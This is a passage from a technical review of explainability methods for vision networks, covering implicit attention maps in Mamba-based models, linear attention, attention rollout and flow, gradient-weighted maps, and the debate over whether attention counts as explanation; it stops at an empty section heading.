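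MambaVision's mixer needs its own version of the formula because it has no multiplicative gate and half of its channels bypass the scan. Hatamizadeh and Kautz added the bypass to compensate for content lost because the scan is sequential. In a stage-three mixer, the scan's matrix therefore describes 160 of the 320 channels, and the other 160 are meant to carry some of what the scan loses. The convolutions also include the next token, so even the scanned half can depend on a token to which the scan's matrix assigns no weight.

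Even a complete matrix is valid only for the image it was computed from. The network computes $a$, $b$ and $c$ from the tokens, so changing a token changes the weights. Suppose $b$ equals $x$, and a token with $x = 1$ contributes 1. If $x$ rises to 2, the original matrix gives a contribution of 2, but the actual contribution is 4 because $b$ has doubled as well. Softmax weights have the same limitation, since they also depend on the tokens. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) gives this dependence as the reason vision Mamba models need special rules for tracing a class score back through their layers.

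*MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026), a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, addresses the problem for VMamba, a vision network that scans the image in four directions. Its method divides the credit for each product among its factors, whereas an earlier method froze the scan's parameters. The scores add up to the difference between the class scores for the image and a reference image, and they can be broken down by position, block, scan direction and mechanism. The sums are exact to floating-point precision. But when Kakati and Puhan intervened on the mechanisms, the effects did not add up in the same way. An exact account of what a block computed therefore doesn't predict what would happen if part of the block changed, and the same is true of implicit attention matrices.

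### Patterns in vision Mamba models

*Visual Attention Exploration in Vision-Based Mamba Models* (2025) provides the most detailed look at such matrices in a trained vision network, examining VMamba on 1,000 test images. The network has four stages, with grids from 56×56 down to 7×7, and each block merges its four scans into one matrix. To compare blocks, the researchers treated each matrix as a high-dimensional point and projected the points onto a plane. Points from different blocks formed separate clusters, so even blocks in the same stage had clearly different patterns.

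Some of these patterns were complementary. In the second block of stage three, a selected patch had strong weights for itself and for patches in its row and column, but the weights for those locations were weaker in the fourth and sixth blocks. A figure that shows only one mixer from a stage can therefore mislead readers about the others.

To study patterns within a block, the researchers averaged its matrices over all 1,000 images. In the first two stages, patches in nearby positions, or in the same row or column, had similar patterns. This structure faded in stage three and was hard to see in stage four. The researchers interpret this as a shift from position to image content, which fits what is known of other vision networks, but the evidence is indirect. Averaging over images removes most of the effect of content, and clusters would be harder to see in stage four anyway because it has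 only 49 patches, compared with 3,136 in stage one.

Their experiment with scan orders is stronger evidence because it changed the suspected cause. They retrained VMamba from scratch with diagonal, spiral and Morton orders (the last follows a curve that visits the image in small square blocks). Accuracy stayed about the same. In the first block of stage two, every patch assigned strong weights to the patches that preceded it in the scan, whichever order was used. With the diagonal order, the streaks in the map ran along diagonals. A map from that block mostly shows the scan route, and would look much the same for a different photograph.

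Ali and colleagues found a related effect in Vision Mamba, which scans forwards and backwards and has a class token within its sequence. On average across the test set, the patches near the class token influenced it most. Neither study examined MambaVision, but it scans in only one direction, so its implicit maps should have an even stronger positional pattern. Subtracting the average map for a given query position, or at least printing it next to the map of interest, would help readers see what is specific to the image.

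### How the derived maps scored

Ali and colleagues tested their maps on small versions of Vision Mamba and the Vision Transformer. They tried raw weights averaged over layers, attention rollout (which multiplies the matrices across layers) and a class-specific method that also uses gradients. For each, they blacked out between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measured the area under the accuracy curve. Removing the highest-ranked pixels first should make accuracy fall quickly, while removing the lowest-ranked ones first should leave it high. The last column below is the difference between the two areas, which would be close to zero for a random ranking.

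| Map | Network | Highest-ranked removed first (lower is better) | Lowest-ranked removed first (higher is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | Vision Mamba | 17.3 | 34.0 | 16.8 |
| Raw weights | Transformer | 20.7 | 40.8 | 20.1 |
| Rollout | Vision Mamba | 18.8 | 41.9 | 23.1 |
| Rollout | Transformer | 20.6 | 43.5 | 22.9 |
| Gradient-based | Vision Mamba | 16.6 | 39.6 | 23.0 |
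| Gradient-based | Transformer | 15.4 | 48.1 | 32.7 |

The implicit maps clearly contain some information about which pixels matter. The scores don't show that Vision Mamba is easier to explain than a transformer, although its raw weights have the better (lower) score in the first test. Vision Mamba also scores lower in the second test, where lower is worse, and Ali and colleagues suggest that it may simply be more sensitive to black patches. They also say that scores from different networks do not rank the networks by explainability. The differences in the last column are a little safer to compare. The two networks are level there on rollout, and the transformer is well ahead on the gradient-based method. The table has no baseline that always highlights the centre of the image, and such a baseline would probably beat a random ranking too.

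Part of the shortfall may come from how the gradient-based method treats channels. For Vision Mamba, it averages the gradients and the matrices separately over channels, then multiplies the two averages. If two channels have weights of 1 and −1 and gradients of 1 and −1, both channels raise the class score, but both averages are zero and the token disappears from the map. Multiplying before averaging would keep the token. Ali and colleagues say that the method may need further adjustment.

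They also compared the maps with outlines of the objects. Raw weights from Vision Mamba classified 67.6% of pixels correctly as object or background, against 59.7% for the transformer, although the transformer had the higher average precision. With gradient-based maps, the transformer scored higher on every measure. Agreement with an outline is evidence of plausibility, so these results add little evidence of faithfulness.

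### Linear attention

Linear attention replaces the softmax with a similarity that factorises into a function of the query and a function of the key:

$$Y = \left(\phi(Q)\phi(K)^{\top}\right)V = \phi(Q)\left(\phi(K)^{\top}V\right).$$

The two forms give the same result, but the second never builds a token-to-token matrix, so it takes little compute for large images. A researcher who wants a map can still build the matrix using the first form. *RNN as Linear Transformer* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) expresses softmax attention, linear attention and Mamba in the common form $Y = MX$, where only the matrix $M$ differs. In this form, Mamba resembles linear attention with a learned decay in place of a fixed mask.

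Yang and colleagues also scored feature maps from the three kinds of network against object masks. Softmax attention scored highest, followed by Mamba and then linear attention. However, these maps show how the class token relates to the image tokens, not the entries of $M$ in a given block. Their main score also replaces any value below 0.5 with one minus that value, so a map that perfectly highlights the background scores as well as one that perfectly highlights the object.

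*Hydra Attention* (Bolya, Fu and colleagues, 2022) takes linear attention to its limit by using as many heads as there are features, 768 in its network. Each head then works with a single number per token, and the weight between two tokens is the product of one number from the query and one from the key. Within a head, every query therefore has the same map apart from a change of scale or sign, whereas the pattern of a softmax map depends heavily on the query. Bolya and colleagues consider an average of the 768 maps meaningless because each feature encodes different information.

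Their alternative is a contribution map. The output for the class token $c$ is a sum over tokens, and token $t$ contributes the vector

$$\phi(Q)^c \odot \phi(K)^t \odot V^t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Bolya and colleagues take the gradient $g$ of the predicted class's score with respect to the layer's output, and use the dot product of this vector with $g$ as the token's brightness.

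Including the gradient lets a map show whether a token raises or lowers the class score, which vector lengths alone can't show. Suppose there are two features and $g = (1, -1)$, so the class score rises with the first feature and falls with the second. Token A contributes (0.3, 0.3) and token B contributes (0.2, −0.2). A's vector has length 0.42 and B's has length 0.28, but A's two effects cancel, so its score is 0, while B's is 0.4. A map of lengths would therefore highlight A, and the contribution map would highlight B.

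So far, the evidence for these maps is only visual. In one misclassified example, the map highlights the wrong dog's head, and in another it misses the bird, which is consistent with the network's mistakes. Bolya and colleagues show only positive scores, so tokens that lowered the class score look the same as tokens that had no effect. They don't test whether removing the highlighted patches changes the prediction. The gradient also describes only the effect of small changes, and the map doesn't show where the tokens got their content. This matters in the most accurate version of their network, where ten layers of softmax attention mix the tokens before the final two layers apply Hydra attention. That version is also a hybrid, though it has no state-space layers.

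### Channel and spatial gates

CBAM, the gating module for convolutional networks, applies its channel gate before its spatial gate. For a feature map $F$, the channel gate is

$$M_c = \sigma\big(\mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{AvgPool}(F)) + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{MaxPool}(F))\big),$$

where the pooling runs over all locations, both terms use the same small network and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. A bar chart can show the resulting factors. The spatial gate then computes its grid of factors from the rescaled features. Neither gate uses queries or keys, so no derivation can turn that grid into a map of where a location got its information.

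The spatial gate also has limited information. It receives only the average and the maximum over channels at each location, so it can't distinguish two regions if those values match in and around them, even if entirely different channels are active. *Attention Mechanisms in Computer Vision* (2021), a survey, adds that the convolution may give the gate too small a receptive field.

Applied papers nevertheless make strong claims for these gates. *SCCAM* (2023), on industrial fault diagnosis, says that visualising feature contributions lets engineers identify root causes directly. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) places CBAM after its network's last convolution and says that the spatial gate finds tumour regions while suppressing the background and skull. It leaves a comparison of the network with and without CBAM to future work, so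 there is no evidence yet that the gate affects the diagnosis.

A bright cell in a gate map means only that the gate kept most of the features at that location, and those features may have been close to zero. A map of the feature norms after the gate would be more informative, as would comparing the prediction with the one the network makes when every gate value is set to the gate's average.

### Showing a softmax map next to an implicit map

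A figure of a hybrid network might show a map from a state-space mixer next to one from an attention block, to compare what each kind of block contributes. The comparison is fair only if both maps show the same quantity, and raw weights differ between the two. Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, and each multiplies a whole value vector. The state-space mixer's implicit weights can be negative and have no fixed sum, and each multiplies a single number.

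Contribution vectors solve most of this problem. For a MambaVision mixer, write $u_j$ for the half of token $j$'s projected vector that goes to the scan and $v_j$ for the half that bypasses it. Let $H_{ij}$ hold one weight per scanned channel, including the convolution, the activation and the $D$ term, and let $G_{ij}$ hold the weights of the bypass. Apart from bias terms, token $j$ contributes

$$W_{\text{out}}\begin{bmatrix}H_{ij}\odot u_j\\ G_{ij}\odot v_j\end{bmatrix}$$

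to the update of token $i$, where $W_{\text{out}}$ is the mixer's final linear layer. The length of this vector has the same meaning as the length of a value-weighted contribution from an attention block, because both are parts of an update to the residual stream. No published study seems to have drawn MambaVision's maps in this way, so how different they would look from plain channel averages is unknown.

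The two maps should also use the same query, grid and colour scale. Stage three of MambaVision-T allows this for a 224-pixel image, because its four mixers and four attention blocks all work on the same 14×14 grid. Tokens that the mixer could not reach should be blank rather than dark, because their zeros come from the scan order. For a query in the top row, almost the entire image would be blank, so a fair comparison needs a query near the bottom. Maps from stages three and four should not share a scale, because they describe updates to different residual streams.

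## Comparing and combining maps across layers

An attention map describes one block, and maps from different blocks of the same network often differ. Some researchers compare the blocks, usually with summary statistics. Others multiply the attention matrices to get a single map that relates the last block to the input tokens. Comparison works in any network with attention weights, but the usual methods of combining maps assume a plain Vision Transformer, and most are not clearly defined for a hybrid such as MambaVision.

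### Attention distance and entropy

Mean attention distance measures how far a head's information travels. If $A_{ij}$ is the weight that query $i$ gives to token $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance in pixels between their cells, the distance for that query is

$$D_i=\sum_j A_{ij}\,d_{ij}.$$

Averaging the attention distance over queries and images gives one number per head. A query that gives 0.5 of its weight to itself, 0.3 to a neighbour 16 pixels away and 0.2 to a token 80 pixels away has a distance of 0 + 4.8 + 16 = 20.8 pixels. Evenly spread attention gives about 116 pixels for a 224-pixel image on either a 14×14 or a 7×7 grid, so this value is a convenient reference for a global head.

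Attention entropy measures how widely a query spreads its weight:

$$H_i=-\sum_j A_{ij}\ln A_{ij}.$$

Attention entropy is 0 when one token receives all the attention and $\ln N$ when all $N$ tokens receive the same amount. The maximum is 5.28 for 196 tokens and 3.89 for 49, so entropies from different stages are comparable only after division by $\ln N$. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) uses both attention distance and entropy to characterise heads as local or global. Distance alone doesn't distinguish a head that spreads its weight over the whole image from one that puts all of it on a single token 116 pixels away, but the second head has an entropy of 0.

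The code that computes these statistics can also bias them. The example by Roy Gosthipaty and Paul drops the class token before computing distances but doesn't rescale the remaining weights. If a patch gives 0.6 of its weight to the class token and spreads the rest evenly, its distance comes out at about 47 pixels instead of 116, so the head looks local.

In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) averaged each head's attention distance over 5,000 images. In networks pretrained on about 300 million images, the lowest blocks had both local and global heads, and all heads in the highest blocks were global. The early heads of large networks trained only on ImageNet did not become local, and these networks were much less accurate. The researchers also compared the outputs of heads in the first block with early layers of a convolutional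 network. Heads with longer mean distances produced features less similar to the convolutional ones. Distance is therefore related to what a head computes, which a heatmap alone doesn't establish.

Attention does not always progress from local to global across layers. *Teaching Matters* (2022) compares Vision Transformers trained in six ways. Four of them had only global heads in the last layers. The other two, MAE and BEiT, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of images, had both local and global heads there. All six had more global heads in the initial layers than around layers three to six. Roy Gosthipaty and Paul found that pretraining on a larger dataset made attention more global, which seems to conflict with Raghu and colleagues' result for early layers. The networks and datasets differ, so the effect of data may depend on the size of the network.

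There is much less evidence for hybrids. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that strongly local attention was less pronounced in early blocks when a convolutional network processed the image first. They suggest that local heads serve a similar function to early convolutions. If so, MambaVision should have few local heads, because its first attention block follows many convolutions and four state-space mixers. Hatamizadeh and Kautz don't report attention distances, so this is only a prediction.

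Attention distances also mean something different in a hybrid. A MambaVision token can contain information from an area more than 143 pixels wide, so a head that reads only from neighbouring cells may still draw on most of the image. In networks with windows, the layout limits the distance before training starts. In the first stage of MaxViT, evenly spread attention has a mean distance of about 14 pixels inside a window and 116 pixels among the regularly spaced tokens. A plot of raw distances would therefore show one local and one global layer even if neither had learned to favour near or distant tokens.

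### What MambaVision's published maps show

Hatamizadeh and Kautz took their maps from self-attention layers in the final stages. Besides the aircraft, the bird and the person holding an object, they show 12 images in an appendix, including spiders, snakes, dogs and containers. They conclude that the patterns are consistent across similar objects, and that the maps capture details such as fur texture and detect object boundaries accurately regardless of the object's position or background.

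The maps' resolution is too low to support some of these claims. Even in stage three, each value covers a square of 16 by 16 pixels, so the maps can't show the texture of fur, and an object's boundary can be off by most of a square's width.

Hatamizadeh and Kautz did not test the maps quantitatively. They report no measure of overlap with object outlines, no comparison between blocks and no consistency score. They also don't state which block, head or query produced each map, or how they chose the images, so readers can't reproduce the maps from the paper alone.

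The paper also presents the maps as support for placing attention in the later blocks. Its accuracy comparison supports that design, since attention in the second half of each stage gave the best result. The maps would add support if they differed from those of the less accurate variants, but the paper has no maps for those variants.

Late layers may produce object-shaped maps in many networks. Yang and colleagues scored each layer's feature maps against object masks. Early layers scored below 50%, meaning the background tended to be brighter than the object, and scores rose with depth. In the last two layers, some attention heads scored high while others contributed little. An author who shows only late layers, or only the best heads, will usually get object-shaped maps.

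### High-norm tokens and registers

In many large Vision Transformers, some of the brightest cells in the attention maps lie on blank background. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet and colleagues traced these artefacts to tokens whose vectors have an unusually large norm, or length. They found this pattern in networks from three families: DeiT-III, which learns from class labels; OpenCLIP, which learns from images with captions; and DINOv2, which learns from images alone.

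*Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025) summarises an analysis by Darcet and colleagues of the largest DINOv2 network. They counted a token as high-norm if its vector was longer than 150. These tokens tended to appear where a patch closely resembled its neighbours, as in a clear sky. Simple classifiers recovered less about a patch's position and pixels from a high-norm token than from a normal one, but more about the class of the whole image. Darcet and colleagues inferred that the network reuses redundant patches to store information about the whole image.

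A bright cell in the sky may therefore have little to do with the sky. The map correctly shows that the network attends to that token, but a person who takes the location literally will misread it. High-norm tokens could also inflate attention distances in late blocks, because a head that sends most of its weight to one storage token in a distant corner counts as global even though it isn't gathering information from across the image.

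To fix this, Darcet and colleagues added several extra learned tokens, called registers, to the input and retrained the network. The registers take over the storage role, and the last block's maps become much cleaner. But attention weight on a register has no location in the image, so the heatmap omits it, just as it omits the class token's weight on itself. The cleaner maps are more plausible and may also make the retrained network easier to interpret, but they don't explain the original network.

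*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) presents a training-free remedy for high-norm tokens. The method identifies the neurons whose activations create these tokens and, while the network runs, moves those activations to an extra token that acts as a register. This addresses the cause, whereas an earlier approach changed only the attention in the last layer and left any effects on previous layers in place. The edited network differs from the original, so anyone who uses its maps to explain the original should check that both make the same predictions.

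Whether a network has high-norm tokens depends partly on how they are defined. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) labels the top 2% of tokens by norm as outliers. A percentile works for networks whose norms differ in scale, but it always labels some tokens as outliers, even when all norms are similar. A fixed threshold such as 150 avoids this problem but may not suit a network with a different scale. A histogram of the norms is more informative, because a real group of outliers would appear separate from the other tokens.

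Vision Mamba models have related artefacts. Yang and colleagues found noisier background activations in Mamba than in self-attention networks. They describe Mamba-Reg, a version of Vision Mamba that places registers at several points along the scan to remove outliers. With 12 evenly spaced registers, the central ones gave the clearest feature maps.

None of these studies examined MambaVision. Measuring its token norms would be easy, but adding registers would be harder. Registers have no position on the grid, so the 3×3 convolution between stages can't process them. The network would have to set them aside before that convolution and put them back into the scan afterwards.

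### Attention rollout

Attention rollout combines the attention matrices of all blocks into one. Abnar and Zuidema designed it for language models in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). In these models, information from different words mixes as it passes through the layers. By the last layer, a token represents more than the word at its position, so the last attention matrix doesn't show which input words mattered.

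The derivation starts from the skip connection, which adds a block's input to its output. If $V_l$ holds the tokens entering block $l$ and $A_l$ is the attention matrix averaged over heads, rollout approximates the block by

$$V_{l+1}=V_l+A_lV_l=(A_l+I)V_l.$$

The identity matrix $I$ represents each token's copy of itself. Every row of $A_l+I$ sums to 2, so halving the matrix makes each row sum to 1 again:

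$$\hat A_l=\tfrac12A_l+\tfrac12I.$$

Multiplying these matrices from the last block to the first gives the rollout matrix $R=\hat A_L\cdots\hat A_2\hat A_1$. Under the approximation, its entry $R_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s final content that comes from input token $j$.

Take two blocks and two tokens, with

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

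Mixing each with the identity gives

$$\hat A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix},\qquad \hat A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.95&0.05\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

The final token 1 can reach input token 1 by two paths. One stays at token 1 in both blocks and has weight 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The other passes through token 2 and has weight 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. Their sum is 0.765. The same calculation for input token 2 gives 0.19 + 0.045 = 0.235. The full matrix is

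$$R=\hat A_2\hat A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.765&0.235\\0.275&0.725\end{pmatrix}.$$

In the last block alone, token 1's attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Rollout reduces this contrast because token 1 had already received content from token 2 in the first block. In a Vision Transformer, the heatmap is the class token's row of $R$, excluding the entry for the class token itself.

The half-and-half mixture has a large effect on the result. Changing the share of the skip connection gives quite different first rows from the same two attention matrices:

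| Share of the skip connection | Input token 1 | Input token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 (standard rollout) | 0.765 | 0.235 |
| 0.8 | 0.902 | 0.098 |

In real networks, this share varies. Raghu and colleagues compared the length of the skip connection's vector with the length of the update added to it. For the class token, the skip connection dominated in the first half of the network, while the updates contributed more in the second half. For patch tokens, the order was reversed. A fixed share of 0.5 therefore misrepresents both kinds of token, often in opposite directions.

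Rollout probably also overstates mixing. In a network of 12 blocks, it gives the path that uses only skip connections a share of $0.5^{12}$, about 0.0002. Yet Raghu and colleagues found that patch tokens in the final block were most similar to the part of the image at their own location.

Multiplying many such matrices also makes the rows of the product more alike. In the example, the two rows of $\hat A_1$ differ by 0.7 in the first column, as do those of $\hat A_2$, so the rows of $R$ differ by 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Twelve such blocks would leave a difference of 0.014, and every query would have almost the same map. This loss of detail may partly explain why Nishankar and colleagues found rollout the most stable method they tested on a Vision Transformer.

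Abnar and Zuidema's evidence comes from text. They trained a small transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then blanked out one word at a time to measure its importance. Across 2,000 examples, last-layer attention had a mean rank correlation of 0.29 with these scores, compared with 0.71 for rollout. But plain attention from the first layer reached 0.69 without any multiplication. On a larger model that classified sentiment, the correlation with gradient-based importance was only 0.09 for last-layer attention and 0.13 for rollout. Abnar and Zuidema urge caution because rollout simplifies so much.

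Rollout simplifies the network by leaving out the value vectors, the MLPs and the differences between heads. It also ignores the class score, so for a photograph of a dog and a cat, the same rollout map would have to explain both why the network predicted "dog" and why it gave some probability to "cat". *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) still keeps rollout, on the grounds that it stays close to how the network routes information. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) adopts a narrower reading that is easier to defend, in which rollout describes propagation through the attention matrices and not how the tokens actually evolve.

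### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's second method treats attention weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes. For each input token, an algorithm finds the largest amount that could flow to it from the chosen output token. A path can carry no more than its narrowest connection allows, whereas rollout multiplies the weights of all the connections along the path.

In the two-token example, the path from output token 1 to input token 1 that stays at token 1 can carry min(0.95, 0.8) = 0.8, and the path through token 2 can carry min(0.05, 0.1) = 0.05. The flow to input token 1 is therefore 0.85, and the flow to input token 2 is 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. The two flows sum to more than 1 because the algorithm computes each separately, so both can use the same capacity.

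Flow tends to give similar scores to a group of strongly attended tokens, so its maps have less contrast than rollout maps. In the verb experiment, both methods had a correlation of 0.70 with the blanking test, and flow's correlation with gradients was slightly higher. Flow misses the same things as rollout because it uses the same averaged matrices and identity term. It also shows what the attention weights would allow, which may be far from what the network did.

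The computation required for flow is a serious obstacle for images. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that computation grows with $dn^2$ for rollout and $d^2n^4$ for flow, where $d$ is the number of layers and $n$ the number of tokens. With 12 layers and 197 tokens, the second expression is about 466,000 times the first. *AtMan* (2023), which explains predictions by manipulating attention, rules out flow for large language models for this reason.

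### Maps that depend on the class

Chefer and colleagues proposed methods in 2021 that bring the class score into the calculation. The simpler one, often called GenAtt, multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. It sets negative products to zero and averages over heads:

$$\bar A_l=\operatorname{mean}_h\big(\max(0,\ \nabla A_l^h\odot A_l^h)\big),\qquad R\leftarrow R+\bar A_lR.$$

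The calculation starts with $R=I$ and goes through the blocks in order. For example, a class token might give a weight of 0.6 to a dog patch and 0.4 to a cat patch. If the gradients of the "dog" score are 2 and −1, the map for "dog" has values of 1.2 and 0. If the gradients of the "cat" score are −1 and 3, the map for "cat" has values of 0 and 1.2. The two maps highlight different animals even though the attention weights are the same.

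The gradient also accounts for the value vectors, which the attention weights leave out. A head's output for token $i$ is $\sum_jA_{ij}v_j$, so if $g_i$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to that output, the gradient with respect to $A_{ij}$ is $g_i\cdot v_j$. A large weight on a value vector close to zero therefore correctly gets a low score, since it adds little to the output. The gradient passes through all later layers, including the MLPs, so it partly accounts for them as well.

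GenAtt has the same two limitations as the contribution maps for Hydra attention. It does not show patches that count against the class, and its gradients describe only small changes.

Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, found another problem with methods that multiply layers together. Products of many small numbers can approach zero. One rollout-based method gave almost entirely blank maps on one Vision Transformer but performed well on another. GenAtt did not have this problem on any of the networks they tested, probably because it adds each layer's contribution to the existing matrix. When the entries of $\bar A_l$ are small, the result is close to a plain sum over layers.

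The paper that introduces PLUS recommends explicitly summing maps across layers. PLUS treats the tokens entering each layer as a new input, computes an attribution map from those tokens to the prediction, and adds the maps together. SkipPLUS adds only the maps from the second half of the network, because the early layers tend to produce noise.

AttnLRP replaces the attention graph with a backward calculation through the whole network. It starts with the predicted class's score, called relevance, and divides it among the inputs of each operation until it reaches the image. If a token's skip connection contributed 3 to a total of 4 and the attention update contributed 1, the skip connection gets three quarters of the relevance, whereas rollout would give it half. In the attention step, AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the attention weights and the values they multiply. It passes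 the weights' share back to the queries and keys using a linear approximation of the softmax.

This covers parts of the network that rollout leaves out, including the MLPs and the calculation that produced the attention weights. The division of relevance still depends on conventions, such as giving half to the weights and half to the values, and a different split would produce a different map. As with MambaLIFT's scores, exact sums don't guarantee correct predictions of an intervention's effect.

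AttnLRP requires a rule for every operation in the network. Nishankar and colleagues used it only on the standard Vision Transformer, because the released software has no specific rules for windowed attention, linear attention or convolutional hybrids. For windowed attention, this looks like a gap in the software more than in the theory, since each window computes an ordinary softmax, but a state-space scan does need its own rules.

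### Why rollout fails in a hybrid

Nishankar and colleagues left rollout undefined for six of their seven transformer-based networks, including Swin, MaxViT and MobileViT. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* also omits it for Swin. Trying to compute rollout for MambaVision-T shows why both papers left it out.

The calculation should start from the row that the classifier uses, but MambaVision has no class token. This is the easiest obstacle to deal with, because the mean of all 49 rows in the last block is a reasonable substitute.

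The two attention blocks in stage four both have 49×49 matrices, so these can be multiplied directly. The two state-space mixers before them have no attention matrix. Rollout over the attention blocks alone ignores any mixing of tokens in such layers. In the two-token example, if a convolution or scan had mixed both tokens evenly before the first attention block, the true shares for token 1 would be 0.5 and 0.5, but rollout would still give 0.765 and 0.235.

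The token grid also changes size between stages. Stage three has 196 tokens, so its attention matrices are 196×196 and can't be multiplied with the differently sized matrices of stage four. The convolution between the stages merges old tokens into new ones, and no attention matrix records which old tokens contributed to each new one.

The attention maps from stage three's four attention blocks can be multiplied as usual, but four more state-space mixers and all the convolutions of the first two stages lie between those blocks and the image. Even a perfect rollout over the attention blocks would only trace back to tokens that already contain information from much of the image.

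Rollout would give a clearly false result in MobileViT. A top-left cell attends only to other top-left cells, so multiplying the attention matrices of one block would leave that cell's map at exactly zero over three quarters of the grid, even though the convolution has already brought in information from those cells.

### Partial repairs

The safest way to combine maps across layers is to stay within one stage. In MambaVision-T, that means multiplying the four attention matrices of stage three or the two of stage four. The product describes how information moved from the tokens entering the stage's first attention block to those leaving its last. The token grid is constant between these blocks and no convolution or scan intervenes, so the calculation requires no assumptions beyond those of ordinary rollout.

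In stage-level maps, the identity term gives a query's own cell a weight of at least $0.5^4=0.0625$ in stage three and $0.5^2=0.25$ in stage four, both about 12 times the average weight per cell. A single-query map will therefore have a bright spot at the query even if the attention blocks gave that cell no weight. Averaging all rows spreads this weight evenly, which avoids the spot but reduces the contrast.

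To connect the stages, a researcher can build a 49×196 matrix $D$ that links each new token to the old tokens it came from. Writing $R_3$ and $R_4$ for the two stage rollouts and $S_4$ for a matrix that represents the state-space mixers of stage four, the combined map is

$$r=\tfrac1{49}\mathbf 1^{\top}R_4\,S_4\,D\,R_3.$$

Each choice of $D$ has drawbacks. Averaging 2×2 blocks is simple, but the network uses a kernel three cells wide that moves two cells at a time. Copying that layout with equal weights makes some cells count more than others, because away from the border a quarter of the old cells feed four new tokens and another quarter feed only one. With an even map in stage four, the cells that feed four tokens would pass on four times as much weight as those that feed one, in a regular pattern unrelated to the image. The real kernel's learned weights differ between channels and can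 be negative, so no single matrix of positive shares reproduces it.

The mixers cause a similar problem. Setting $S_4=I$ leaves them out. Their implicit attention matrices are a better choice in principle, but the weights are signed and differ by channel, so they aren't shares. The lengths of contribution vectors could serve as shares, but they don't account for contributions that cancel out.

A one-directional scan also adds a bias. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout favours the start of the sequence when tokens can only draw on earlier ones. With three tokens and two such layers that spread their weight evenly over the available tokens, multiplying the matrices gives the last token a weight of 0.61 on the first token, 0.28 on the second and 0.11 on itself. This happens even though neither layer gives the first token extra weight. In MambaVision, the bias would be towards the top-left corner.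 Decay in the scan would weaken it, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

Resampled rollout thus combines several rough approximations, and an error in $D$ or $S_4$ affects the whole map. It would be hard to tell from the map whether a bright region came from the attention weights or from the links between stages.

 

Summing avoids the links. Mehri and colleagues' PLUS works with any attribution method, including ones that need no attention matrices, such as multiplying each token by the gradient of the class score. In MambaVision, a researcher could compute one such map for the tokens entering the attention blocks of stage three and another for those entering the attention blocks of stage four, enlarge both to the same size and add them. Each map would account for every later layer, including scans and convolutions, because the gradient passes through all of them. Mehri and colleagues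 tested only plain Vision Transformers, so the approach is unproven for hybrids. It would still place each score at a token's location, even if the information in that token came from far away.

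## Arguments and proofs about attention as explanation

A researcher who offers an attention map as an explanation may be claiming one of three things. The weakest claim is that the map shows where a token collected information in one block. A stronger claim is that the map ranks image regions by their influence on the network's output. The third is that the map gives people a reason they can use, for instance when deciding whether to trust a prediction.

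Each claim needs its own evidence. Suppose a map from a hybrid's last attention block is brightest on a bird's head. If the code extracted the weights correctly, the map accurately records which tokens the block drew on, although a value-weighted map would be a better record. The token at the head's position may also hold information from elsewhere in the image. The claim about influence is true only if changing the head alters the class score more than changing the darker regions does. Testing whether the map helps anyone requires a study with people. Most of the published dispute is about influence, but writers on both sides often switch from one claim to another.

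### Agreement and uniqueness

The debate began with text classifiers. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that attention weights should meet two conditions to explain a prediction faithfully. The weights should agree with other measures of importance, such as gradients or the effect of deleting a word, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. If a film review gets the same negative score whether the attention is on "waste" or on "was", a heatmap that highlights "waste" doesn't show that this word was responsible. Most of the recurrent networks they tested met neither condition.

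Testing the first demand requires a reliable standard of comparison, and there may not be one. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and deletion are not ground truth, and that how much correlation is needed to call attention reliable is subjective. *Is Attention Explanation?*, a survey of the debate by Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022), describes a comparison by Neely and colleagues in which established explanation methods agreed only slightly with one another. When an attention map disagrees with one of these methods, either may be wrong.

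Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the first demand but object to how Jain and Wallace tested the second. The parts of a network that compute attention weights are trained together with the rest. Overwriting the weights by hand breaks that link, so the result is weak evidence of what a trained network would do. They also argue that attention provides "an explanation; not the explanation". A classifier that reduces a 179-word review to a single number can reach that number in many ways, and the existence of another way doesn't make the one it used a false explanation.

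Their position is less favourable to attention than the title suggests. They think an explanation need not be unique if it only has to be plausible. If it has to show how the input led to the output, they agree that it would be a problem if a model could make the same prediction with very different attention weights, and they trained such models for some tasks. The two papers' disagreement about influence is mainly over what counts as a fair test.

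The cause that Jain and Wallace suspected matters most for hybrids. Their recurrent encoder had already mixed the words before attention began, but the heatmap placed the weights over the original words. The weights agreed much more closely with the other measures when the encoder processed each word separately. MambaVision similarly applies convolutions and state-space scans before attention. A plain Vision Transformer also mixes its tokens from the first block onwards, but its first attention block starts from separate patches. Agreement is therefore likely to be weaker in a hybrid, though this is an inference from the order of the layers, not a measurement.

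### Degrees of faithfulness

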